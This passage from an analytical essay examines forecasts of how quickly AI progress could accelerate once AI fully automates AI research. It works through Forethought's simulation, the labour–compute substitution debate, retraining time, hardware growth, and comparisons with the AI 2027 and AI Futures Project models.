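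They also give limits of about six OOMs for better chip technology and five for producing more chips with energy captured on Earth, so reaching the limits of software would not end AI progress. They find it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after about three OOMs, and that better and more plentiful chips would later cause a second acceleration. The slowdown would come well before the estimated software limit, much as it does in Forethought's simulation when r starts near 1.2.

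### Could a shortage of compute end it sooner?

Erdil and Barnett doubt that software progress would get that far. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that an explosion could run short of compute for experiments long before software reached its limits. The company could ease that shortage by getting more chips, which would not raise a limit on software.

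Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought sets it at 1, so more labour can always partly make up for scarce compute. Below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much of the other is available. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, they say, an explosion would end before software had improved by even one order of magnitude.

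If labour and compute initially have equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, even unlimited labour could make the combined research input only about five times as large. ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour would already make it 4.5 times as large, so the extra AI researchers made possible by later software improvements could raise it by at most another 13%. Each improvement would also make the next one harder to find.

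The conclusion is only as reliable as the figure of 0.7, and factories are a poor guide to AI research. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI. As further evidence, they note that among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in compute for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments are important, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

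They also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of researchers' work without dramatically speeding up progress. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because METR has found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributes most of the change to AI. But a doubling is well below the fivefold maximum calculated above, so it is consistent with an elasticity of 0.7.

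Forethought says its model predicts that the explosion will probably last for at least several OOMs. This is true of fast progress, but less clearly true of acceleration. With a limit 11 OOMs away, r has to start above 1.1 for acceleration to last one OOM, which happens in 54% of Forethought's draws. In the other 46%, acceleration ends sooner or never begins. For acceleration to last three OOMs, r has to start at about 1.4 or higher, which happens in 44% of draws.

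## From the estimates to a number of months

Forethought turns its estimates into months with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation runs the same four lines of code many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs.

### One run, step by step

Each run begins by drawing four values independently: an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, returns to research (r) between 0.4 and 3.6, a parallel-labour exponent (p) between 0.15 and 0.6, and a distance to the limit of between 6 and 16 years of AI progress. The distance comes from a uniform distribution and the other three values from log-uniform ones.

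The run then divides the recent software doubling time of three months by the speed-up to get the length of the first doubling after deployment. The rule for doubling times gives the length of each later doubling, with r falling a little each time. Adding up the lengths gives the time when each doubling ends.

The three-month doubling time starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include work done after initial training, then halves it because it counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. The doubling time affects the result only by setting how many rounds of feedback fit into a year's worth of progress. If r stayed at 1 and the speed-up were 8, three years' worth of AI progress would take nine months whatever the doubling time, because a longer doubling time also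 means fewer doublings in each year's worth of progress.

The last step converts doublings into years of AI progress. At eight doublings per year, three years of progress is 24 doublings and ten years is 80.

The distance to the limit needs the same conversion, for which Forethought uses two different figures. It usually describes a year of progress as a tenfold rise in effective compute, which would put the median limit of 11 years about 73 software doublings away. But in a note on the simulation, it assumes that effective compute doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold rise, which puts the limit 88 software doublings away. (If those four doublings were of software instead, even the most distant limit would be 64 doublings away, and no run could contain ten years' worth of progress, but some do.) The calculations below use 88.

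### What the percentages show

The table gives Forethought's results. For comparison, the last column shows what the same draws would give if software kept improving at its initial speed until it reached the limit.

| Progress | Fits into | Forethought's simulation | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 18% | 10% |
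| At least 10 years | Four months | 12% | 0% |

At constant speed, fitting three years of progress into one year requires a speed-up of 6, and fitting it into four months requires a speed-up of 18. Fitting ten years of progress into one year would require a speed-up of 20 and a limit at least ten years of progress away. Fitting ten years into four months would require a speed-up of 60, which is outside Forethought's range.

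The feedback loop hardly changes the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year, because it speeds up some runs and slows down others, and the two effects roughly cancel. But it almost doubles the chance of fitting three years into four months, and no run fits ten years into four months without it.

It also spreads the outcomes widely. In 41% of runs, three years' worth of progress fits into four months. In another 16% it takes between four months and a year, and in the remaining 43% it never fits into a year. When the progress does fit into a year, it fits into four months nearly three quarters of the time. The median time is therefore between four months and a year, but only about one run in six falls in that range, so someone who plans for the median should expect to be wrong by a lot in either direction.

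When Forethought reran the basic simulation to compare it with two variants, the 57% became 56% and the 18% became 17%. The inputs are far less certain than that, and Forethought advises against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

The percentages refer to the fastest period in each run, so they include some runs that start more slowly. Suppose a run has a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.6, a p of 0.3 and a limit 11 years away. It makes 2.3 years' worth of progress in the first four months after deployment and takes 4.6 months to reach three years' worth. Progress keeps accelerating, and the four months that start about three months after deployment bring 4.8 years' worth. The simulation therefore counts this as a run with three years of progress in four months, although it would not count if the four months were measured from deployment.

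The percentages are therefore upper bounds for a window that starts at deployment. The difference is probably largest in the four-month rows, because a short period can fall entirely within the fastest part of a run. In a fizzle, the two ways of counting give the same result because the first months are the fastest.

### A run with median values

The basic case uses Forethought's median for each input: a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, a p of 0.3 and a limit 11 years away. The table shows how long software takes to reach each further year's worth of AI progress.

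| Years of AI progress after ASARA | Time since deployment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 5.0 months |
| 3 | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 10.3 months |
| 5 | 15 months |
| 6 | 26 months |
| 7 | 6 years |
| 8 | 41 years |

The first doubling takes 11 days. The doublings then get shorter, and the sixteenth takes about eight and a half days. By then r has fallen to 1, and software is improving almost 11 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. After that, progress slows, returning to its initial speed about nine months after deployment.

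In this run, the first year brings 4.4 years' worth of AI progress, and the second brings another 1.4. Ten years' worth would take more than a million years, even though the limit is 11 years' worth of progress away. Three years' worth takes slightly more than seven months, and would take 7.7 months if the limit were 73 doublings away instead of 88.

This run doesn't accelerate much. The initial speed-up alone would have fit the first three years' worth of progress into nine months, and the feedback loop shortens that by less than two months.

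How long the later progress takes depends almost entirely on how r falls. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the limit, three years' worth of progress would take 6.2 months, not much less than the seven months it takes if r declines steadily. But ten years' worth would take 10.3 months instead of a million years. Since the steady decline is only an assumption, the seven-month estimate is much more trustworthy than the model's estimates for later progress.

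### Changing one value at a time

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their medians. It uses the ends of Forethought's range for each input except r, which it halves and doubles.

| Input | Low value | Time for 3 years of progress | High value | Time for 3 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 29 months | 32 | 1.8 months |
| Returns to research, r | 0.6 | 12 years | 2.4 | 3.2 months |
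| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 8.1 months | 0.6 | 6.0 months |
| Distance to limit | 6 years | 9.3 months | 16 years | 6.9 months |

The initial speed-up divides every duration in the run by the same factor, so varying it alone across its range changes the answer from under two months to almost two and a half years.

Lowering r changes the time much more than raising it does. Doubling r saves about four months, while halving it adds more than eleven years. Even strong acceleration takes some time to build up, because the first doubling takes 11 days whatever r is. At the top of Forethought's range, where r is 3.6, three years' worth of progress still takes 2.7 months, including 1.9 months for the first year's worth. There is no similar limit on how slow progress can become. At the bottom of the range, where r is 0.4, three years' worth would take more than six centuries.

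The other two inputs make little difference here. The input p amplifies the gap between r and the threshold of 1, which is small when r is 1.2, and three years' worth of progress ends well before most of the possible limits. With an r much further from 1, p would matter more.

#### When returns are low

In the twelve-year fizzle, where r is 0.6, the first year after deployment still brings a year and a half's worth of AI progress. But after about 15 months, software improves more slowly than it did from 2020 to 2024, even though AI is doing all the research.

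This happens partly because the simulation adds no chips. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson considers the case where r is below 1 but compute keeps growing exponentially. The automated workforce then grows with the supply of compute, and more capable models make each researcher more productive. Total research labour therefore grows faster than the number of human researchers does today. Feedback from better software speeds this up further, by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2.5 if r is 0.6.

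With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast as before. If growing compute still supplies the other half of progress at its old rate, overall AI progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. Three years of progress at the old rate would then take about 17 months. The fizzle in the simulation shows how far software alone could advance AI if returns were weak, so it is a poor guide to what would happen at a company that kept buying chips.

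#### Ten years of progress

The time needed for ten years' worth of progress depends on the inputs differently. Quadrupling the initial speed-up alone would only cut it from a million years to 250,000. Moving the limit from 11 to 16 years' worth of progress away helps more, but with an r of 1.2 the ten years' worth would still take 21 years.

Raising r has the largest effect. With the other inputs at their medians, r has to start at about 2.2 for ten years' worth of progress to fit into the first year. If r starts at 2.4, that much progress takes 5.6 months. In 22% of Forethought's draws, ten years' worth of progress fits into the first year.

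In that run, software makes three years' worth of progress in the first 3.2 months and the next six years' worth in only 18 days. At the peak, it doubles in less than five hours. Progress then slows as software approaches the limit, and the tenth year's worth takes almost two months. The 18-day stretch is hard to believe. If building and testing a better AI takes even a few days, the generation time that Ord describes would make that stretch considerably longer. The total would still be only months, though, unless each generation took much longer than a few days or brought only a small improvement.

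Finnveden changed the settings in Forethought's online version of the model to see what keeps the chance of ten years of progress in one year down to 18%. The chance rose to about 60% when he removed the limit on software. It rose by about as much when he instead set r to 3.6 in every run, which leaves the limit as the main obstacle. When he kept r constant until software reached the limit, the chance was 33%. Forethought's figure is lower because ten years of progress in one year requires both high returns and a distant limit, and because Forethought assumes that progress slows long before the limit.

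Finnveden found that the approach to the limit lowered the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10 percentage points. That chance depends mainly on the initial speed-up and r.

Davidson agreed with this analysis but thought it gave reasons to be more sceptical about the ten years. Even if r were 4 when ASARA arrived and the limit were 15 orders of magnitude away, r might well fall below 1 after the first few orders of magnitude. His simulation keeps r above 1 for most of that distance, so he considers it too aggressive on this point. But his test with more distant limits raised the chance of fitting 15 years of progress into four months from about zero to about 10%.

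### Starting before full automation

In the basic simulation, the speed-up appears all at once when the company deploys ASARA. Forethought also ran a "gradual boost" variant that begins with today's AI and an initial 10% boost to software progress. The boost then rises linearly over five years to a value drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Forethought attributes this rise to compute, which increases about 4,000-fold over the five years and then stops.

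| Progress | Fits into | Gradual boost | Basic simulation, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 59% | 56% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 48% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 32% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 24% | 12% |

The estimated explosion is more dramatic with a gradual start, even though such a start leaves ASARA fewer easy improvements. Forethought attributes this to its use of more aggressive inputs. It raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7, with a range from 0.57 to 5.1, and moved the median limit from 11 to 14 years away, with a range from 9 to 19.

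The lower inputs of the basic simulation already account for progress made before ASARA. The variant simulates that progress, so using the same inputs would count it twice. Davidson has said that the variant gives a slower takeoff with the inputs unchanged. The higher percentages therefore come from the new inputs and don't show that a gradual start makes progress faster.

The variant has another problem that makes it unsuitable for estimating the time left after full automation. Its rule for doubling times assumes that each doubling of software also doubles the research labour. This is true when AI does all the research, but the published equations apply the rule from the first day, when AI speeds up research by only 10%.

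Under those equations, a run with a final speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and the variant's median values for r and the limit produces about nine years' worth of AI progress in its first two years. At that point the boost is only about fourfold, and it keeps growing for three more years. The fastest year in this run therefore comes well before the company has the automated workforce that is supposed to cause it.

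In reality, people would do much of the research during those years, and they would hold the loop back because better software doesn't produce more people. So the 32% and the 24% are probably too high, even if the new values of r and the limit are right. The variant does support the weaker conclusion that three years of progress in one year is slightly more likely than not in both simulations, and that ten years in one year is unlikely.

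### What smooth trends leave out

Every run in the simulation follows a smooth curve, with no year-long stalls and no discovery that suddenly makes a new kind of AI possible. Forethought says the simulation therefore underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. The current approach to AI might stop yielding progress shortly after ASARA arrives, or a superhuman researcher might find a fundamentally better one.

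The second possibility matters for Forethought's upper bound. Forethought concludes that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, and potentially more than 10 times, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. The upper bound follows almost directly from the simulation's inputs, because thirty years' worth of progress would require software to improve by 30 orders of magnitude and no draw allows more than 16. The simulation doesn't include a change of paradigm, so it can't be evidence that one is unlikely.

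The smooth curves also don't show where the training data would come from. AI companies have recently made progress by training ever larger models on text that people had already written, and automated researchers can't find another supply as large as the internet. Davidson calls the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model, and of most work on the subject. Automated researchers would have to create their own data, for example by building virtual environments for practice or by working through tasks and recording the results. This could be slow and expensive. But Davidson notes that internet text is badly suited to teaching many practical skills, so a curriculum made for the purpose might work much better.

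The model also assumes a smooth trend in intelligence. It treats smarter researchers as equivalent to a larger number of copies, which seems wrong for discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could make. Davidson argues that the model only needs each further step in ability to speed up research by the same factor as the last. His median inputs imply that a tenfold rise in effective training compute makes researchers about four times as productive. When he estimated the same quantity from a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's figures for differences between experts, he got a factor of only 2.2. He took this as a sign that he may have given intelligence too much weight, although he also found some of the lower figure's implications implausible. If the lower figure is right, r is also lower and fewer runs accelerate.

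One reader of the report objected that a simulation with so many guesses in it looks more rigorous than it is, and that people will overestimate the evidence behind the percentages. Davidson sympathized with this worry, but he thought that dropping the simulation would have made the forecast worse, because he would have understood less well what his guesses implied and others couldn't have replaced them with their own.

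Both are right about different figures. The simulation is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, and Finnveden needed it to test the ten-year result. But the percentages depend on which draws are included. If one doubts that the initial speed-up could be below 4, for instance, and removes those draws, a quarter of the runs disappear, most of them slow. There is no measurement of ASARA that could show whether those runs should be included.

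## Experiments, retraining and new hardware

The times in the last section assume a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses for chips in AI research: running the AI researchers, testing ideas in experiments and training new models. Forethought's simulation models the first use closely, but it assumes that extra researchers can always partly make up for a lack of experiments, and it includes training time only in the initial speed-up.

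### Can researchers replace experiments?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher then rises. When labour and compute have equal weight, economists usually combine them like this:

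research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At Forethought's elasticity of 1, research input is the square root of (labour × compute). At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute). In the second case, if a company starts with one unit of each and adds only labour, its research input is about 1.8 with ten units of labour and 1.998 with 900. More labour can never bring it to 2.

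The table shows how much research input grows when only labour increases.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times | 900,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 949 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 23 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ten times the labour helps by similar amounts in the first three rows. The rows differ much more at 900 times the labour, where ASARA starts. The length of the window depends on how much each doubling of labour beyond that point adds.

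The next table applies the formula to the run with median values. It keeps the initial speed-up at 8 so that only the feedback changes, and it allows for crowding among copies as before.

| Elasticity | r when ASARA arrives | Time for 1 year of AI progress | Time for 3 years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 0.91 | 0.9 | 3.4 months | 24 months |
| 0.83 | 0.6 | 4.2 months | 5.3 years |

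With a slightly lower elasticity, progress in the median run therefore slows instead of accelerating mildly. At an elasticity of 1, each doubling of software raises the pace of research by 23% through the extra labour. At 0.83, the gain is only 11% because labour is already so plentiful, yet ideas get harder to find as quickly as they do at 1. The share of Forethought's draws in which progress accelerates falls from 58% at an elasticity of 1 to 44% at 0.91 and 27% at 0.83.

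The initial speed-up falls less. The formula that gave 15 at an elasticity of 1 gives 7.5 at 0.83, close to Forethought's median of 8. Erdil and Barnett used 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing. At that elasticity the formula gives about 4, and three years' worth of progress would take about 25 years.

(Forethought's reduction of r for fixed compute allows only for the loss of past growth in compute, not for the possibility that labour becomes a poorer substitute as it becomes more abundant.)

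### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could estimate the elasticity from how far the companies shifted towards compute.

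Their first model uses the raw amount of research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour would then be an excellent substitute for compute. With the initial speed-up still at 8, the median run would make three years' worth of progress in less than two months. (The formula would put the initial speed-up itself at almost 80, well above Forethought's range.)

The second model counts near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the biggest training runs. Training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, so each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable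 from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

So one dataset supports both a window of weeks and no software explosion. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They prove that with an elasticity below 1, software can improve explosively on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that condition implausible because it would also let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion.

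The data can't support a firm conclusion in either case. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu apply a single ratio to every company in every year. That ratio comes from a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

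This assumption weakens the second model most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, and that number is the input whose effect the model is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The model also explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but a close fit is expected because compute per employee is calculated from training compute, which is also one of the explanatory variables.

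The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the second result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it. Its standard error is 0.10, so 1 can't be ruled out. In the table of windows, 0.89 falls between the rows for two years and for more than five years.

### Davidson's reply

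Davidson answered the objection about experiments in April 2025, four months before Whitfill and Wu published their paper. His reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is mainly about estimates from the wider economy, which he had been told range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

He points out that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

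Davidson also expects the elasticity to be higher in the long run, because people eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories may take years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks. They could also choose the routes to better AI that need the fewest large experiments, such as improving scaffolding.

To estimate the elasticity for AI research, he asks how fast software could improve today if a company had unlimited superintelligent researchers but no extra chips. An elasticity of 0.7 implies a maximum of five or six times the present pace. He considers a maximum below 10 times implausible and doubts it is even as low as 30 times, since such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and have far better ideas. He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. The argument is a little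 circular, because anyone who thinks experiments are a serious bottleneck will find a low maximum more plausible than he does.

Davidson's strongest argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. In the median run, this would raise r to 2.4, and three years of progress would take less than two months.

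Better algorithms don't let a company run more useful experiments if those experiments have to be near-frontier, meaning close in size to the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm makes the largest run and the experiment equally more effective, so the company can run no more experiments of that relative size than before. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a great deal over ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Progress should have slowed over that time if these experiments were essential, but it has not.

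That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It also suggests that researchers have become better at learning from small experiments. If a company can predict the results of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, it can test a thousand times as many ideas. The length of the window may therefore depend less on the elasticity than on whether AI researchers can keep shrinking their experiments.

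Davidson thinks that an elasticity as low as 0.83 would make little difference while AI labour is one to three orders of magnitude above today's human labour, but a large difference from about five. ASARA starts at almost three orders of magnitude, and fewer than seven doublings of software would bring it to five. Seven doublings are less than one year's worth of AI progress, so most of a three-year window would fall in the stage where he expects the bottleneck to matter.

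His forecast, which allows for this, gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude (five years' worth of progress in Forethought's units) in under a year without new hardware. The simulation gives a 57% chance of three years' worth of progress and an 18% chance of ten, but it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1.

### Training each new generation

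Eth and Davidson name experiments and training time as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A better training algorithm doesn't give a company more capable AI researchers until the company has trained a model with it, which can take months.

The company can use some of its software gains to shorten the training runs, since an algorithm that needs half the compute can finish in half the time. For example, according to Whitfill and Wu, discoveries by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system cut the training time of language models by 1%.

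Forethought's retraining variant assumes that the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical explosion, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software. One more doubling now goes into faster training, so it takes about six. In the simulation's code, if x is the exponent that sets how much each doubling time changes, Forethought replaces it with:

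x ÷ (1 + |x|)

The headline results barely move.

| Progress | Fits into | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 57% | 56% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 14% | 12% |

The obstacle makes ten years of progress slightly more likely, which seems odd. Part of the difference may be chance, but the formula also lets the company train for longer when progress slows, which partly makes up for the slower improvement in software. This matters a lot near the limit, where a doubling now takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, instead of 4.6 times. In the median run, ten years' worth of progress would take about two thousand years instead of more than a million.

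The median run takes less than two days longer to make three years' worth of progress, because it accelerates so little that training hardly needs to get faster. If r starts at 2.4, the window grows from 3.2 months to 3.6.

Halving a training run may take more than one doubling of software. By Forethought's conversion rate between training efficiency and software, it should take two. The pace would then double after about seven doublings instead of six, and the window with r at 2.4 would be about four months.

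The length of the first training run is the more serious problem. The variant covers only how training times change after ASARA arrives, because Forethought says its estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training. But in the median run, the first year's worth of AI progress takes 2.7 months, so if training a new model takes 100 days, the first successor to ASARA won't be ready by then. Until it is, the company can only improve its existing models, for example through fine-tuning and scaffolding.

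An earlier Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines this case with a spreadsheet model. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining roughly triples the length of the explosion, to more than ten months unless the other inputs are extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the length, to more than seven months. This slowdown is larger than in the theoretical analysis because that analysis assumes training runs are already very short when the explosion begins.

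The company chooses how long its training runs last. It could train ASARA for four months to make it as capable as possible, or use many short runs to get new models into its research sooner. A company that expects fast progress has a reason to prefer short runs, since a model that takes four months to train may be out of date by the time it is finished. But a short run uses less compute, so it produces a less capable model.

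### More chips after ASARA

New hardware shortens the window. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Together these have allowed the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so this growth wouldn't stop when ASARA arrives.

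With more chips, the company can train larger models, run more AI researchers and run more experiments. The table gives a rough estimate of the combined effect if compute keeps growing slightly more than threefold a year, as Forethought assumes it has in the past.

| Case | 3 years of AI progress, fixed chips | 3 years of AI progress, growing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Median values | 7.3 months | 5.5 months |
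| Initial speed-up of 2 | 29 months | 14 months |
| Elasticity of 0.83 | 5.3 years | 14 months |

A fast explosion is over before many new chips arrive, so hardware makes little difference to it. New chips shorten a slow explosion considerably, especially when experiments are the bottleneck, because they supply the compute that experiments need. The very long windows in the earlier tables are therefore possible only if the supply of chips also stops growing.

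The same applies to later progress. On fixed chips, software in the median run makes seven years' worth of progress in six years, then slows so much that reaching ten years' worth takes a million years. If hardware kept growing at its old rate, it would add three years' worth in those first six years, bringing the total to ten, even if the extra chips didn't speed up software research at all.

AI could also make hardware improve faster. Better AI can design better chips, which provide more compute for the next generation of AI. It can also help produce more chips, first by managing factories and supply chains and eventually by controlling the robots that build new factories. Forethought estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to keep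 accelerating are also the slowest to start, because they depend on manufacturing and construction.

The loops also strengthen one another. Suppose each doubling of software produces only enough extra research labour for another 0.8 of a doubling at the same pace. Software progress alone would then slow down. If each doubling also led to better chips worth a further 0.3 of a doubling, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, though only as quickly as the chips arrived.

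*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

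Six years is the time until growth in the model becomes infinite. Any finite amount of progress would come sooner, so the figure isn't an estimate of the window. The result is more useful as a reply to the objection about experiments. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. For chips, many of those tasks are physical, and Genewein and colleagues warn that AI can't speed up manufacturing arbitrarily.

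## Other forecasts of the same interval

Forecasts of how long AI would take to get from automated research to something far more capable range from seconds to decades. The forecasters disagree about AI and also measure different intervals. Davidson's 2023 forecast starts when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, one of Eli Lifland's starts when AI can replace a company's programmers, and several widely quoted figures from November 2026 start from that month.

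### The earlier estimates

The fastest estimates are among the oldest. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was uncertain how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, but found days or weeks plausible. Forethought describes its own forecast as more conservative than Bostrom's.

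Forethought's simulation only just allows an interval of days or weeks. If every input takes the most favourable value in its range and retraining takes no time, software improvements produce three years' worth of AI progress in eleven days. Even then, the first doubling takes almost three days, so no run can finish within seconds.

Davidson's 2023 framework estimates the length of an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes his method. He used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could do all the tasks, then estimated how much less would be enough for 20% of them. The interval is the time effective compute takes to cross this gap. For example, if the gap were four orders of magnitude and effective compute kept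 rising tenfold a year, crossing it would take four years, or less if AI sped up the research along the way.

Most of the roughly three years in his median forecast would pass before ASARA arrives. Only his guess of less than a year for the next step, to AI far above human professionals, covers the same interval as Forethought's window.

With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, the model's date for full automation was 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project finds that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the date by a decade and still be roughly right about the interval, although faster growth in effective compute would also shorten the interval.

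### AI 2027: human research time divided by a speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland published a research supplement on takeoff, the rise from automated research to superintelligence, alongside the AI 2027 scenario. They rely less on estimates of r than Forethought does. They estimated how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if people would need 20 years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes the research 40 times as fast, the interval is six months.

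Forethought's calculation starts in much the same way as Kokotajlo and Lifland's, by dividing the time that software progress used to take by the speed-up. But Forethought fixes an amount of progress, so it knows how long that amount took in the past and has to guess what AI could do at the end of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead fix what AI can do at the end. Because nobody has built such an AI, they have to guess how long people would need to build it.

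The length of the interval depends as much on the speed-up from AI as on how long the work would take people. At the AI 2027 team's speed-ups, work that would take people ten years would take two years with a superhuman coder and nine days with a superhuman AI researcher. Most of the calendar time therefore passes before AI learns to choose experiments as well as the best people do, and the interval's length depends mainly on how soon AI learns this after it masters coding.

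Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, roughly six to nine months later. The scenario begins earlier than some of its authors expected in reality; Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

Forethought estimates, in what it calls a rough calculation, that its model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 team's median. The comparison is also inexact because the AI 2027 forecast starts from a superhuman AI researcher, which is more capable than ASARA, Forethought's starting point.

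The slowest forecasters expect a takeoff lasting decades. They think a shortage of compute will hold back AI, and the time it takes to build factories will hold back the economy that supplies the compute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's reply to the point about AI, which is that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, so making algorithms improve ten times as fast on constant compute would make AI as a whole improve five times as fast. This doesn't answer Erdil and Barnett's objection about experiments.

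### A model of research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 calculations with a single model that covers both the arrival of automated research and what follows. The model uses five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, with taste that matches the best human researcher |
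| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. After that, better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then comes mainly from research taste, which lets a company learn more from each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the last, even without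 more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". The condition is similar to an r above 1, but Forethought starts from measurements of how fast software becomes more efficient, while the AI Futures Project has to estimate how fast taste improves with hardly any data.

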